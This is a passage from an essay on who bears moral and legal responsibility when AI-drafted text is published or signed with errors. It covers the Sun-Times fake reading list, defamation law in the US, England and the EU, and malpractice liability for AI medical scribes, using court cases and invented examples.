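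A manager who never saw the false sentence can still be responsible for conditions that let many errors through. In the invented newsroom from the earlier worked example, four reviewers with five minutes per draft missed 8.4 errors a day. With the original 20 minutes, they would have missed only about 2.5 of the same 14.4 errors. The shortage of time accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.4, or 70%. Nobody can tell which errors those are, so the reviewers can still be blamed for each one, and the manager's share can be seen only in the total.

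That calculation also shows why managers can't take all the blame. Some errors would have escaped anyway, and a reviewer might have missed others through laziness. Being busy shouldn't automatically excuse a signer either. De Fine Licht includes among the things workers can control how carefully they check, whether they use AI, and whether they tell others about their constraints. A doctor who has told the clinic that thirty notes in half an hour is too many has a better excuse than one who signs them for a year without complaint. This assumes that complaining is safe, and we can infer little from a doctor's silence if the last person who complained lost shifts.

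Besides setting headcount, managers decide whether to reward speed or accuracy, what training to give, and whether AI drafts must be labelled as such. De Fine Licht therefore prefers changing working conditions to punishing people, and would reserve sanctions for high-stakes work and for people who repeatedly and deliberately leave their checking to others. That seems sensible for medical notes, provided hospitals can tell when people do this deliberately, which requires a record of workloads as well as errors.

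### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement called "Heat Index" with a list of recommended books. The list credited real authors, but more than half of the books did not exist. It attributed one invented title, *Tidewater*, to Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the supplement. According to Bauder (2025), the freelancer Marco Buscaglia admitted that he had used AI for research and not double-checked the results.

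Buscaglia had sold the list to King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicator that licensed the section to the newspapers. The Sun-Times was in effect the signer, because the list had no byline and, as Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) notes, the section's cover carried the newspaper's name with no sign that the content came from elsewhere.

| Question | Buscaglia | King Features | Sun-Times |
|---|---|---|---|
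| Could they have known? | Yes, by looking up the titles | Yes, in the same way | Yes, in the same way |
| Did they have time? | Not known | Not known | Nobody spent any time on it |
| Did they have the source? | Yes, any library catalogue | Yes | Yes |
| Could they refuse? | Yes, by not filing the list | Yes, by not distributing it | Yes, by not printing it |
| Did they choose the arrangement? | He chose to use AI | It chose to sell the section | It chose to buy the section and not review it |

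Buscaglia deserves blame by this test. He told 404 Media that the mistake was "so obvious" and that he had no excuses (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). A very short deadline or very low pay might soften that judgment, but he claimed neither.

King Features said that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI. That complaint is reasonable, but an editor can check that a book exists without knowing how the writer found it. The newspaper had a somewhat better excuse, because it had paid an established company for finished pages. Victor Lim of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section. Lim explained that the paper had historically not reviewed such inserts because they came from a newspaper publisher (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such trust can be reasonable, but the newspaper's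 readers had not agreed to it and could not tell that the paper was relying on it.

Lim's explanation suggests that the decision not to assign a reviewer mattered more in this case than the staff cuts, although about a fifth of the Sun-Times staff had taken buyouts two months earlier. If the paper had never reviewed these inserts, a full newsroom would probably have printed the list too. The cuts may have made bought-in pages more attractive, but King Features was already supplying them.

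Buscaglia took most of the blame, partly by choice. NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* quotes an email in which he wrote, "It's on me 100 percent," and said the mistake had nothing to do with the Sun-Times. King Features ended its relationship with him. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, also accepted some responsibility. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem* reports that she called it unacceptable that the paper had not told readers the section came from outside its newsroom. It also reports that subscribers would not be charged for that edition.

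Buscaglia can be fully to blame without reducing anyone else's share. He was not in a moral crumple zone, because he had full control over his list. But he was the easiest of the three to replace, and he was the one who lost work. Firing him did not change the arrangement that let the list into print. Unless King Features or the newspapers began checking the inserts, the next freelancer's invented books could have reached readers the same way.

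## Who is liable when a published AI draft is false

Marco Buscaglia lost a client over the invented books, but they probably gave nobody grounds to sue, because a novel that doesn't exist harms no one's reputation. Defamation law covers false statements that damage an identifiable person's reputation, and libel is defamation in writing. In law, "publishing" a statement means passing it to at least one person other than its subject, so a single email can be enough.

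Most errors in AI drafts don't make the publisher liable. A newspaper that misreports the expiry date of a federal programme, for example, owes its readers a correction but not damages. The legal risk comes from drafts that name people, especially when the model mixes up who did what, as apparently happened with the women's accounts at the Sacramento Bee.

American courts usually judge a publisher by what its people knew or should have known. A model has no legal state of mind, so the court must look at the people around it. A newspaper that removes a reviewer also removes someone who might have known a sentence was false.

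### An unread court report

Suppose an American newspaper publishes 300 AI-written summaries of local court hearings each week without anyone reading them first. At one hearing, a man pleads guilty to stealing $40,000 from a youth football club. The club's treasurer, Anna Weiss, had noticed the missing money and reported him. The summary says that Weiss pleaded guilty, and it stays online for three days until her employer sees it.

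Lawyers already expect cases like this. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an article by the US law firm Haynes Boone, gives an example in which an AI tool confuses two football players with the same name, and one of them sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform. *Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a real AI answer that used the word "however" to join one man's biography to that of another man, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. A court sent that dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling.

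The summary names Weiss and accuses her of a crime, and people have read it. American law generally protects fair and accurate reports of court hearings, but the summary is not accurate. Her case would therefore depend on whether the newspaper was at fault.

### What a private person has to prove

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states cannot hold a publisher liable for defaming a private person without some fault. Most states require negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. The Daily Record (2025) says publishing an unverified AI-generated statement about a private person could meet that standard.

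One way to think about reasonable care is a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 in a case about a runaway barge. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Suppose that reading a summary takes three minutes and costs $1.50, that one summary in 1,000 defames somebody, and that each defamatory summary does $20,000 of damage. The expected harm is $20 per summary. If a reader would catch half of these errors, each $1.50 check prevents $10 of harm on average, and skipping it looks negligent. The check is worth its cost unless fewer than about one summary in 6,700 is defamatory.

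A tool that defames someone three times in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of making no false accusations in a test on 1,000 hearings. The newspaper could cite a clean test of that size as evidence that the rate is lower than three in 1,000. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 6,700, it would have to check about 20,000 summaries, more than a year's output.

A jury deciding whether a publisher was negligent is likely to hear what careful newsrooms normally do, and most newsrooms with published policies promise human review. Breaking that promise doesn't automatically prove negligence, but a publisher would struggle to argue that a check it had promised was unnecessary.

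Weiss could not win simply by showing that the newspaper knew AI makes mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, writing that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every error, however careful it had been. Weiss would therefore need to identify a reasonable precaution that the newspaper failed to take, most obviously having someone read the summary.

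Courts in many states don't expect a newspaper to recheck a reputable news agency's story before reprinting it, unless the newspaper has reason to doubt it. That defense seems weak for a newspaper that publishes an AI draft, because the tool's maker warns that it can be wrong.

Good faith alone doesn't protect a publisher from a negligence claim, because an honest mistake can still be careless. In August 2026 a jury found the New York Times liable for wrongly reporting that Alabama basketball player Kai Spears was at a fatal shooting, according to the Free Speech Center's *Jury says New York Times defamed Alabama basketball player with incorrect story*. The case involved human reporting, not AI. The Times called the error "an honest mistake" and disputes the verdict.

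### Why a public figure has a harder case

Now suppose that Weiss is also the city's mayor. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", a standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). They must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or published it with reckless disregard for whether it was, but they don't have to show spite.

The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the state of mind must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication, so it is not enough that the organisation had the correct information somewhere.

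That helps a publisher with no reviewers. In *Sullivan*, the Times had printed an advertisement without checking it against its own news files, which would have revealed errors. The Court considered this negligence at most. The newspaper in the example is in much the same position, because the court record contained the right name but no one at the newspaper compared it with the summary.

*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) made the standard more precise. A candidate for office had repeated a source's false accusation on television without checking it. The Supreme Court ruled that failing to investigate was not reckless unless the speaker had serious doubts about the truth. An editor who publishes the summary without opening it would therefore probably win, but one who reads it, wonders whether the mayor really stole the money, and publishes it anyway could lose.

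The Court acknowledged the objection that this puts "a premium on ignorance". It replied that claiming good faith isn't enough to protect a publisher who, for example, made the story up or circulated one so improbable that only a reckless person would have done so. A claim that a mayor pleaded guilty to stealing from children might be improbable enough, but someone would have to notice it first.

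It is also unclear what making a story up means when a model does it. A person who invents an accusation knows it is false, but a company whose software invents one may not. In *Starbuck*, Adams nevertheless listed the claim that Google's AI fabricated its sources among the allegations that could support actual malice. That ruling was preliminary, and courts would be making a big change if they came to treat a model's fabrications as the publisher's own lies.

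### Whether cutting reviewers can be evidence of fault

In the treasurer's case, her lawyers could ask for the newspaper's staffing records, the review time per summary, and any warnings from employees that the reviewers could not keep up. If the newspaper once had someone read each summary and ended that practice to save $450 a week, a jury could well see that as a lack of reasonable care.

The mayor's best precedent would be *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989). An Ohio newspaper had printed an accusation that a candidate for judge used "dirty tricks" in his campaign. The candidate and several others had already denied it, but the newspaper never interviewed the witness most able to confirm or refute the story and did not listen to a tape the candidate had supplied. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper because purposely avoiding the truth is different from merely failing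 to investigate. But the Court said that neither a profit motive nor an extreme departure from professional standards is enough by itself to prove actual malice.

A manager who cuts reviewers to save money has probably not avoided the truth in this sense. Recklessness normally means being aware that a particular statement is probably false. If the manager knows that one summary in 20 contains an error, each summary is still 95% likely to be right.

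The mayor would need to show more than that the publisher arranged for nobody to read accusations of crime, though one could reasonably argue that such a publisher has, morally, avoided the truth about all of them. *Harte-Hanks* involved one story that the newspaper already had reason to doubt. Evidence closer to that would be an automatic warning on the summary that a manager told staff to ignore, or an email saying that it was safer not to look.

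A company could also gain the missing knowledge from a complaint. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 AI outputs that he says are false, many accusing him of sexual assault or other crimes. His letters had reached Google's legal department before the first of the 22 outputs appeared on 14 August 2025. Google argued that the letters did not show that the people responsible for its AI had that knowledge.

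Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. Adams noted that few rulings explain what the "brought home" requirement means for AI, and that running AI tools is "certainly a team effort". At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, so Starbuck has not yet proved anything.

A newspaper's position would also change after a complaint. If the mayor's office writes on Monday and the tool repeats the accusation in Friday's round-up, a lawyer can ask who at the paper read the letter. With fewer staff, a complaint may take longer to reach anyone. Even the New York Times was slow to notice the reader's question about the Poilievre quotation.

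### England and Wales, where fault is not required

In England and Wales, defamation claimants don't have to prove fault. They must show that the defendant published a defamatory statement about them and, since the Defamation Act 2013, that it caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The defendant must then prove a defence, such as truth.

In *Newstead v. London Express Newspaper* (1940), a newspaper correctly reported that a Harold Newstead had committed bigamy. Another Harold Newstead, a hairdresser in the same part of London, sued, and the Court of Appeal held that the newspaper could be liable even though it had not meant him. The jury awarded him a farthing, so he would probably fail the serious harm test today. A treasurer falsely reported to have pleaded guilty to theft would be much more likely to pass it.

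Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that a claimant may struggle if only one person saw an AI's false statement and didn't believe it. The law is also unsettled on who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's answer. Neither problem for claimants would do much to protect a newspaper that published the answer on its own website, where anyone could read it.

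The newspaper might use the public-interest defence in section 4 of the 2013 Act. It would have to show that the statement was on a matter of public interest, as court cases usually are, and that the newspaper "reasonably believed that publishing the statement complained of was in the public interest". The belief is harder to show, because the section refers to the particular statement, and nobody at the newspaper knew this one existed.

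The newspaper could reply that its editors believed court summaries in general served the public. Section 4 also requires judges to allow for editorial judgement, but that helps little if nobody exercised any judgement about the text. In *Economou v. de Freitas* (2016), the judge, Mark Warby, said a belief is reasonable only if the defendant has made the enquiries and checks one could reasonably expect of them. The defence would therefore probably fail for an unread summary, although no English court seems to have decided the point.

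If nobody at a publisher reads a draft before it goes out, that can help the publisher in an American court and hurt it in an English one. A mayor suing in America has to show that somebody at the newspaper knew the text was false or doubted it, while a newspaper in England has to show that somebody there considered the text and had good reason to publish it. The table shows how the invented case might go under different facts.

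| What happened at the newspaper | US: Weiss as a private person | US: Weiss as mayor | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the summary | Good case for negligence | Would probably lose | Publisher probably liable |
| An editor checked it against the court record but missed the error | Weaker case | Would almost certainly lose | Publisher has a better chance with section 4 |
| An editor seriously doubted it but published it | Strong case | Good chance of winning | Section 4 would probably fail |
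| The tool repeated it after a complaint | Strong case | Depends on who knew about the complaint | Section 4 would probably fail |

A British publisher that made an honest mistake can also make an offer of amends, which includes a correction, an apology and compensation. If the claimant refuses, the offer can serve as a defence unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and defamatory. This is probably more useful than section 4 for a summary that nobody read before publication, but the publisher still has to offer to pay.

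### Dividing liability among reporter, editor, publisher and vendor

Anyone who helps publish a defamatory statement can generally be sued for it. In the United States, courts look at each person's own fault. A reporter who pastes a model's answer into a story without checking it might be liable, but one whose name goes on a story without her knowledge, like Kaitlin Durbin at the Plain Dealer, should not be. Claimants have good reason to sue the employer, which is usually liable for its staff's negligence at work and has more money.

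In England, the Defamation Act 1996 gives some protection to people who unknowingly help to distribute a libel, provided they took reasonable care. That protection does not cover authors, editors or commercial publishers. The Act defines an editor as someone responsible for a statement's content or for the decision to publish it. A manager who sets up automatic publication could arguably fall within that definition without reading a summary.

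It is less clear when the AI vendor shares the liability. Section 230 broadly shields American websites from liability for what other people post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain why it does not protect AI-generated content. The same reasoning should largely apply to a newspaper's AI summaries, because they come from the newspaper's own tool rather than from a reader.

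A vendor can still win, as OpenAI did in *Walters*. The court gave three independent reasons: the journalist could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover. According to Tedone, the journalist knew ChatGPT's limits, had seen repeated warnings, and concluded that the accusation was false before acting on it.

If he had printed the accusation, the warnings that helped OpenAI could have counted against him and his publisher. Newspaper readers would not have seen the warnings, and he could hardly have claimed that nobody told him the tool was unreliable. So a vendor's warnings can leave more of the liability with whoever signs the work.

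Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have a stronger case than Walters because it can point to lost business. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI-generated claims that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Former customers said they had cancelled contracts after finding such claims in Google searches, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether Google is liable.

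On 28 May 2026 a court in Munich held Google directly liable for falsely tying companies to fraud in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google argued that users could check the links, but the judges called the overview "a self-contained statement", as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, and found that nothing warned readers it might be unreliable.

Google returned a similar answer even after the companies sent it a formal legal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google now faces fines of up to €250,000 for each breach of the court's order, but has said it will appeal. The German case was about stopping the false claims, which doesn't require proof of fault, so the ruling does not contradict *Walters*.

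No court seems to have ruled yet on a newspaper's liability for text that a model drafted. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) reports on a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case over AI-generated content, which may provide an early answer. Contracts can settle in advance who ultimately pays, for example by requiring a vendor to reimburse a newspaper for damages. But they don't stop Weiss from suing the newspaper, because she never signed them.

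### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

The European Union leaves defamation largely to its member states, but its AI Act sets a common rule on labelling. Under Article 50(4), publishers and others must disclose when they use AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They are exempt if the text has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

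The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, including to texts written earlier but published after that date. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave makers of existing AI systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it gave publishers no extra time to label text.

Under European Commission guidelines (2026), review means that people with relevant knowledge and judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text, and they must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, "cursory editorial approval" or simply having a policy is not enough.

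If AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. To keep the exemption, a European publisher with a tool like McClatchy's would have to review each rewritten version, even if an editor had already approved the original story.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public must be able to find the responsible party's contact details easily. Those details would have helped readers of sites with invented bylines. But the responsible party can be the publishing company, so the exemption doesn't require any individual to sign the article.

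This definition is demanding but hard to enforce. Suppose a website's two editors have 240 AI-written articles to review each day and six hours each to do it, which gives them three minutes per article. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can review 48 and must label the other 192. They could also click "approve" on all 240 and label none, which takes less time than reviewing everything and avoids a label that might put readers off. To an outsider, the articles would look as if someone had checked them.

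The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) does little to expose this. It is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories that use the exemption need a policy that names who is responsible and describes the measures and staff allocated to review, but they don't have to document individual reviews.

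An authority could at least divide the reviewers' hours by the number of articles, as in the example, and ask whether anyone can check an article's facts in three minutes. There is good reason not to demand more, because governments that could inspect a record of every editorial decision might use it to pressure journalists or identify their sources. And without any exemption, publishers would have to label carefully edited articles the same way as articles nobody had read.

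Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. Anyone who thinks a publisher has broken the rule can complain. But someone defamed by a published article gets no compensation under Article 50.

The labelling rule might still help a falsely accused person in court. If an unlabelled article turned out to be AI-written, the publisher would have to either say that somebody had fact-checked it and explain how the false accusation survived, or admit that it should have been labelled. A publisher that claims the exemption may therefore find it harder to argue that nobody knew what the article said.

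Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* recommends reviewing contracts with journalists and distributors so that the duty to label falls on whoever makes the decisions. This is sensible because a freelancer can't know whether an editor will run the finished text through a model again.

### Press regulators

Press regulators can act on errors that defame nobody. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) covers most large British newspapers, though not the Guardian or the Financial Times. Under the Editors' Code, its members "must take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information" and must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. The duty to correct applies even if the paper took care, and both duties apply regardless of who or what wrote the text. A newspaper would find it hard to show that it took care over a summary that nobody read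 before publication.

The German Press Council goes further and says explicitly that publications which adopt its code are responsible for all their editorial content, including anything generated by AI. The United States has no comparable national regulator, so an American reader with a complaint depends mostly on the newspaper's willingness to correct its errors.

A complaint to IPSO is free and doesn't require proof of serious harm, but the usual remedy is a published correction or ruling. If Anna Weiss had lost her job over the false report, she would probably still have to sue to recover her wages.

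## Who is liable for a signed medical note

A false statement in a medical note can harm a patient's reputation, but the greater danger is that another clinician will act on it. A patient injured that way would normally sue for malpractice (negligence by a professional). Nobody seems to have won a malpractice verdict over an AI scribe's error yet, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about faulty records.

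### What the signature attests

Under Medicare's signature rules, a clinician who signs a note is responsible for it even if AI drafted it, but that doesn't make the signer liable for every error. A clinician who reads the note with reasonable care and still misses an error is not negligent.

A doctor quoted in the American Medical Association's *Using health AI in the exam room* says that "100% of the responsibility is on the physician who signs the note". That is good advice about how carefully to read, but courts can also hold a hospital or a vendor liable. According to the article, reviewing a day's notes may take 15 minutes, which is 45 seconds per note for a doctor with 20 patients.

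The note also supports a bill. Medical Economics (2026) warns that an unchecked AI note can get doctors into trouble with regulators even if no patient is hurt, because doctors attest when they enroll in Medicare that their claims will follow the rules.

### How a wrong note becomes a malpractice claim

A presentation published by the National Academies describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

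Suppose a doctor called Lee signs such a note. Three weeks later the patient, Ruth Cole, arrives at a hospital with pneumonia, too confused to list her medicines. Patel, the doctor on duty, reads Lee's note and prescribes tacrolimus, and Cole's kidneys fail. Cole has to prove four things to win damages from Lee.

| Element | Cole's case | Lee's possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Lee was treating her and had to keep a competent record | Hardly any |
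| Breach | Lee signed a plan that reversed the actual decision | A careful doctor could have missed it too |
| Causation | Patel prescribed the drug because of the note | Patel would have prescribed it anyway |
| Harm | Her kidneys failed | The infection damaged them, not the drug |

Duty is usually easy to establish. Unutzer writes in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* that courts across the United States have recognised a professional duty to prepare competent records.

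Breach depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. Lee had made the opposite decision that day, so even a quick reading of the treatment plan should have revealed the error. Lee might reply that most doctors only skim their AI notes, but that argument is weaker than it used to be. The American Law Institute publishes summaries of the law that influence judges. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) explains that the Institute's malpractice summary, approved in May 2024, relies less on what doctors customarily do and more on reasonable care, so Lee isn't necessarily excused even if every doctor in the clinic signs without reading.

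Causation is often harder to prove. If the pharmacy's list still showed tacrolimus too, Patel might have prescribed it regardless of Lee's note, and Cole's claim against Lee could fail. Patel may also have been careless, because blood tests on admission would probably have shown that the patient's kidneys were not working properly. Patel's carelessness would not normally clear Lee, since courts often treat a later doctor's mistake as a foreseeable result of the first doctor's mistake. A jury might instead divide the damages between them. Unutzer considers the risk greatest where patients rarely see the same doctor twice and each clinician relies heavily on earlier notes.

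If a pharmacist had questioned Patel's order before the first dose, Cole would have no malpractice claim, even though Lee's mistake would have been the same. Most careless signatures therefore never lead to a lawsuit. If 5% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as in the Davis pilot, doctors miss half of these, one missed error in 100 injures somebody, and one injured patient in 50 sues, there is one claim for every 200,000 notes. A health system with 2.5 million AI-drafted notes would face 12 or 13 claims. Only the 5% comes from real data, but the calculation shows how a tiny risk per note can still matter to a large employer.

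Even a harmless error can hurt a doctor in court. Mikel Daniels, a podiatrist in Maryland, joked during a visit about how long a patient had been coming to the practice, and the AI scribe recorded it as 427 years. In *The hidden liability of ambient AI*, published by Becker's ASC, Daniels imagines a lawyer reading that line aloud years later and asking what else in the note is untrue.

### Nurses who co-sign

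Some notes also need a nurse's signature. *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors*, an article on a nursing website, says the law requires nurses to review and co-sign AI-generated notes, but it cites no statute. The requirement probably varies with the state, the employer and the type of note.

A nurse who co-signs should answer for failures of nursing care, not for the doctor's choice of drug. If a nurse heard Lee tell Cole to stop taking tacrolimus and then co-signed "Continue tacrolimus", Cole could reasonably argue that the nurse was negligent. Cole would find it much harder to blame a nurse who joined the case later and could not have known what Lee said.

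The same article mentions a survey in which 29% of nurses reported that they couldn't edit AI-generated notes. A nurse in that position can refuse to sign, or correct the note in a separate entry. A hospital that requires nurses to approve notes they can't correct would have trouble arguing that the nurses alone were at fault.

### When the employer is liable

Cole would probably sue Lee's employer as well. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its staff's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. This liability is harder to establish when a doctor is an independent contractor, as many in American hospitals are.

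*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review of medical AI, describes extending the principle by treating the software as a subordinate, so that the clinician or hospital supervising it is responsible for its mistakes. For AI scribes, this could make a clinic liable even when the doctor had checked the note carefully. That would help patients, but it would be a considerable change from a system based on human negligence.

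An employer can also be negligent itself. Medical Economics lists failing to validate a tool, train its users or audit the results among a hospital's risks. Cole's lawyers could also argue that Lee had too many patients to review the notes properly. They would have to show that a reasonable employer would have allowed more time, and that Lee would then have caught the error. Both are hard to prove because there is no accepted minimum time for reviewing an AI draft.

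As in the treasurer's libel case, earlier warnings from staff would help, such as an email from Lee about the workload. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), a commentary by an analyst at a medical billing company, recommends tracking how many notes doctors sign without edits. If Lee's clinic did this and saw that Lee had not changed a word in three months, it would have to explain why nobody asked about it.

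In England, Cole would normally claim against the NHS organisation that treated her, and a state-backed scheme would pay any damages. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns organisations that they may still be liable for claims over AI, particularly where they have a "non-delegable duty". An organisation with such a duty can have someone else do the work but remains liable if the work is done carelessly. The guidance recommends clear contracts with suppliers to limit the financial risk. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls liability for AI claims in the NHS "largely uncharted".

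### What the vendor's contract can and can't do

Most scribe contracts require the doctor to approve all output and broadly disclaim liability, according to Medical Economics. A contract may also include an indemnity, in which one side promises to reimburse the other for certain losses. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026) points out that these clauses are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often vendors agree to pay.

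As with a newspaper's contracts, these terms don't stop the injured person from suing. Cole would probably bring a product liability claim against the vendor, which requires a defect in the product. Cole could argue that the scribe should have marked the sentence as uncertain. Jennifer Geetter, a lawyer interviewed by Healthcare Dive, says a human would be more comfortable asking about something unclear, whereas an AI scribe settles the ambiguity without telling the doctor.

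The vendor would reply that it had told doctors to check every draft. Under American law, a manufacturer of drugs or medical devices can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. If a court applied the same rule to scribes, the warning would help the vendor and hurt Lee, much as ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI in the *Walters* libel case. The warning would help less against a claim that the scribe's design was defective, especially if rival products already flag uncertain sentences. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product. A 2024 European Union directive expressly counts it as one, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

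Liability also depends on whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device. Gerke and Simon explain in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (2025) that in the United States a scribe probably isn't a device if it only transcribes and does not interpret or analyse the record. Gerke et al. conclude in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate these tools, others must make sure they are safe. Device makers sometimes argue that FDA authorisation blocks patients' claims under state law, but a scribe company without authorisation can't use that defence.

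The MHRA, the British medicines regulator, clarified on 29 July 2026 that scribes intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review will generally not be medical devices, but those intended to support diagnosis or take clinical actions automatically will be. A year earlier, according to SSLMCs, a body representing family doctors, NHS England had told organisations that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least the lowest class of device status.

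*AVT* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, says that a manufacturer can't avoid regulation with a disclaimer if it makes medical claims elsewhere. But simple scribes are exempt on the assumption that a clinician will review their output. If the clinician has no time to do so, patients lose the main safeguard that made lighter regulation seem reasonable.

### Whether the doctor is the cheapest cost avoider

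The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the party who could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a financial reason to take any precaution worth its cost.

At first, this seems a strong argument for holding Lee liable. Lee knew what the decision was, had to open the note anyway, and could have corrected it in seconds. Patel would have had to track Lee down. The clinic would have had to pay somebody to compare the note with the recording, and the vendor's engineers knew nothing about Cole.

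The argument is weaker once we consider all the notes Lee has to sign. Lee doesn't know in advance which one is wrong, so catching the error means checking every note. If the clinic books 20 visits of 20 minutes each and leaves no time for review, spending an extra minute on each note adds 20 minutes of unpaid work to Lee's day.

The clinic could instead drop one visit and give Lee about a minute more for each of the other 19 notes. In the JAMA study of American scribe users, extra visits brought in roughly $80 each, so this would cost the clinic about $4 per note. If the extra minute prevents more than $4 of harm per note on average, the clinic should drop the visit. But Lee can't make that choice without control of the schedule, and the clinic has little reason to if it keeps the $80 while Lee bears the cost of the errors.

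Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff partly anticipated this in 1972 when they asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. A doctor who owns a practice and sets its hours can do both. If the doctor is an employee with a fixed schedule, the employer is more likely to be the best-placed party, and can also see how often errors turn up across the clinic.

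Vicarious liability already makes many employers pay for their doctors' negligence, which gives them some incentive to allow time for review. Insurance weakens that incentive by spreading the cost of claims. The doctor may also face consequences the employer doesn't, because American insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a federal database that hospitals check when hiring.

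The vendor may be the cheapest cost avoider for errors that software can catch. A prompt asking Lee to confirm every drug the draft starts, stops or continues might take five seconds per note, and the vendor could build it once for all its customers. If the prompt caught even a fraction as many dangerous errors as an extra minute of reading, it would take far less time per error caught. Only the vendor or the clinic can add such a prompt, though Lee could still be at fault for clicking through it.

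Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) worry in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could end up in a legal version of the moral crumple zone. They mainly discuss AI that recommends decisions, where a doctor may have no way to tell whether the advice is right. Lee had more control because the error contradicted something Lee had just said.

### What insurers and health authorities tell doctors

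Official advice nearly always leaves responsibility with the signer. According to TMLT's *Using AI medical scribes*, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, says doctors remain fully responsible for their documentation however they produced it. Bala reports that Australia's safety commission takes the same position on clinicians who use scribes. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says staff are "professionally responsible" for the information a scribe collects for them.

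The Texas Medical Liability Trust (TMLT), which insures doctors against malpractice claims, recommends setting aside time each day for review and discourages automatic signatures. If an error turns up after signing, the doctor should add a dated correction and leave the original text legible, as Texas rules require. In Cole's case, a correction in the first three weeks might have prevented the injury if Patel had seen it.

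Malpractice insurance would probably cover Lee. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that the company does not exclude AI. But some other insurers are adding terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting coverage to uses the FDA has approved. Doctors should check how such a clause treats AI scribes, because the FDA doesn't normally review them.

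None of this advice gives an employed doctor the right to a lighter schedule. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, asks hospital boards to ensure that staff are trained and that somebody is clearly accountable for reviewing the output. It also says users must check AI-generated information before anyone relies on it for patient care. But it doesn't ask boards to confirm that clinicians have enough time to do this, and it promotes scribes partly as a way to create "capacity for additional appointments". An NHS organisation could follow every recommendation in the letter and still use all the time saved to see more patients.

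### What deleting the recording does to proof

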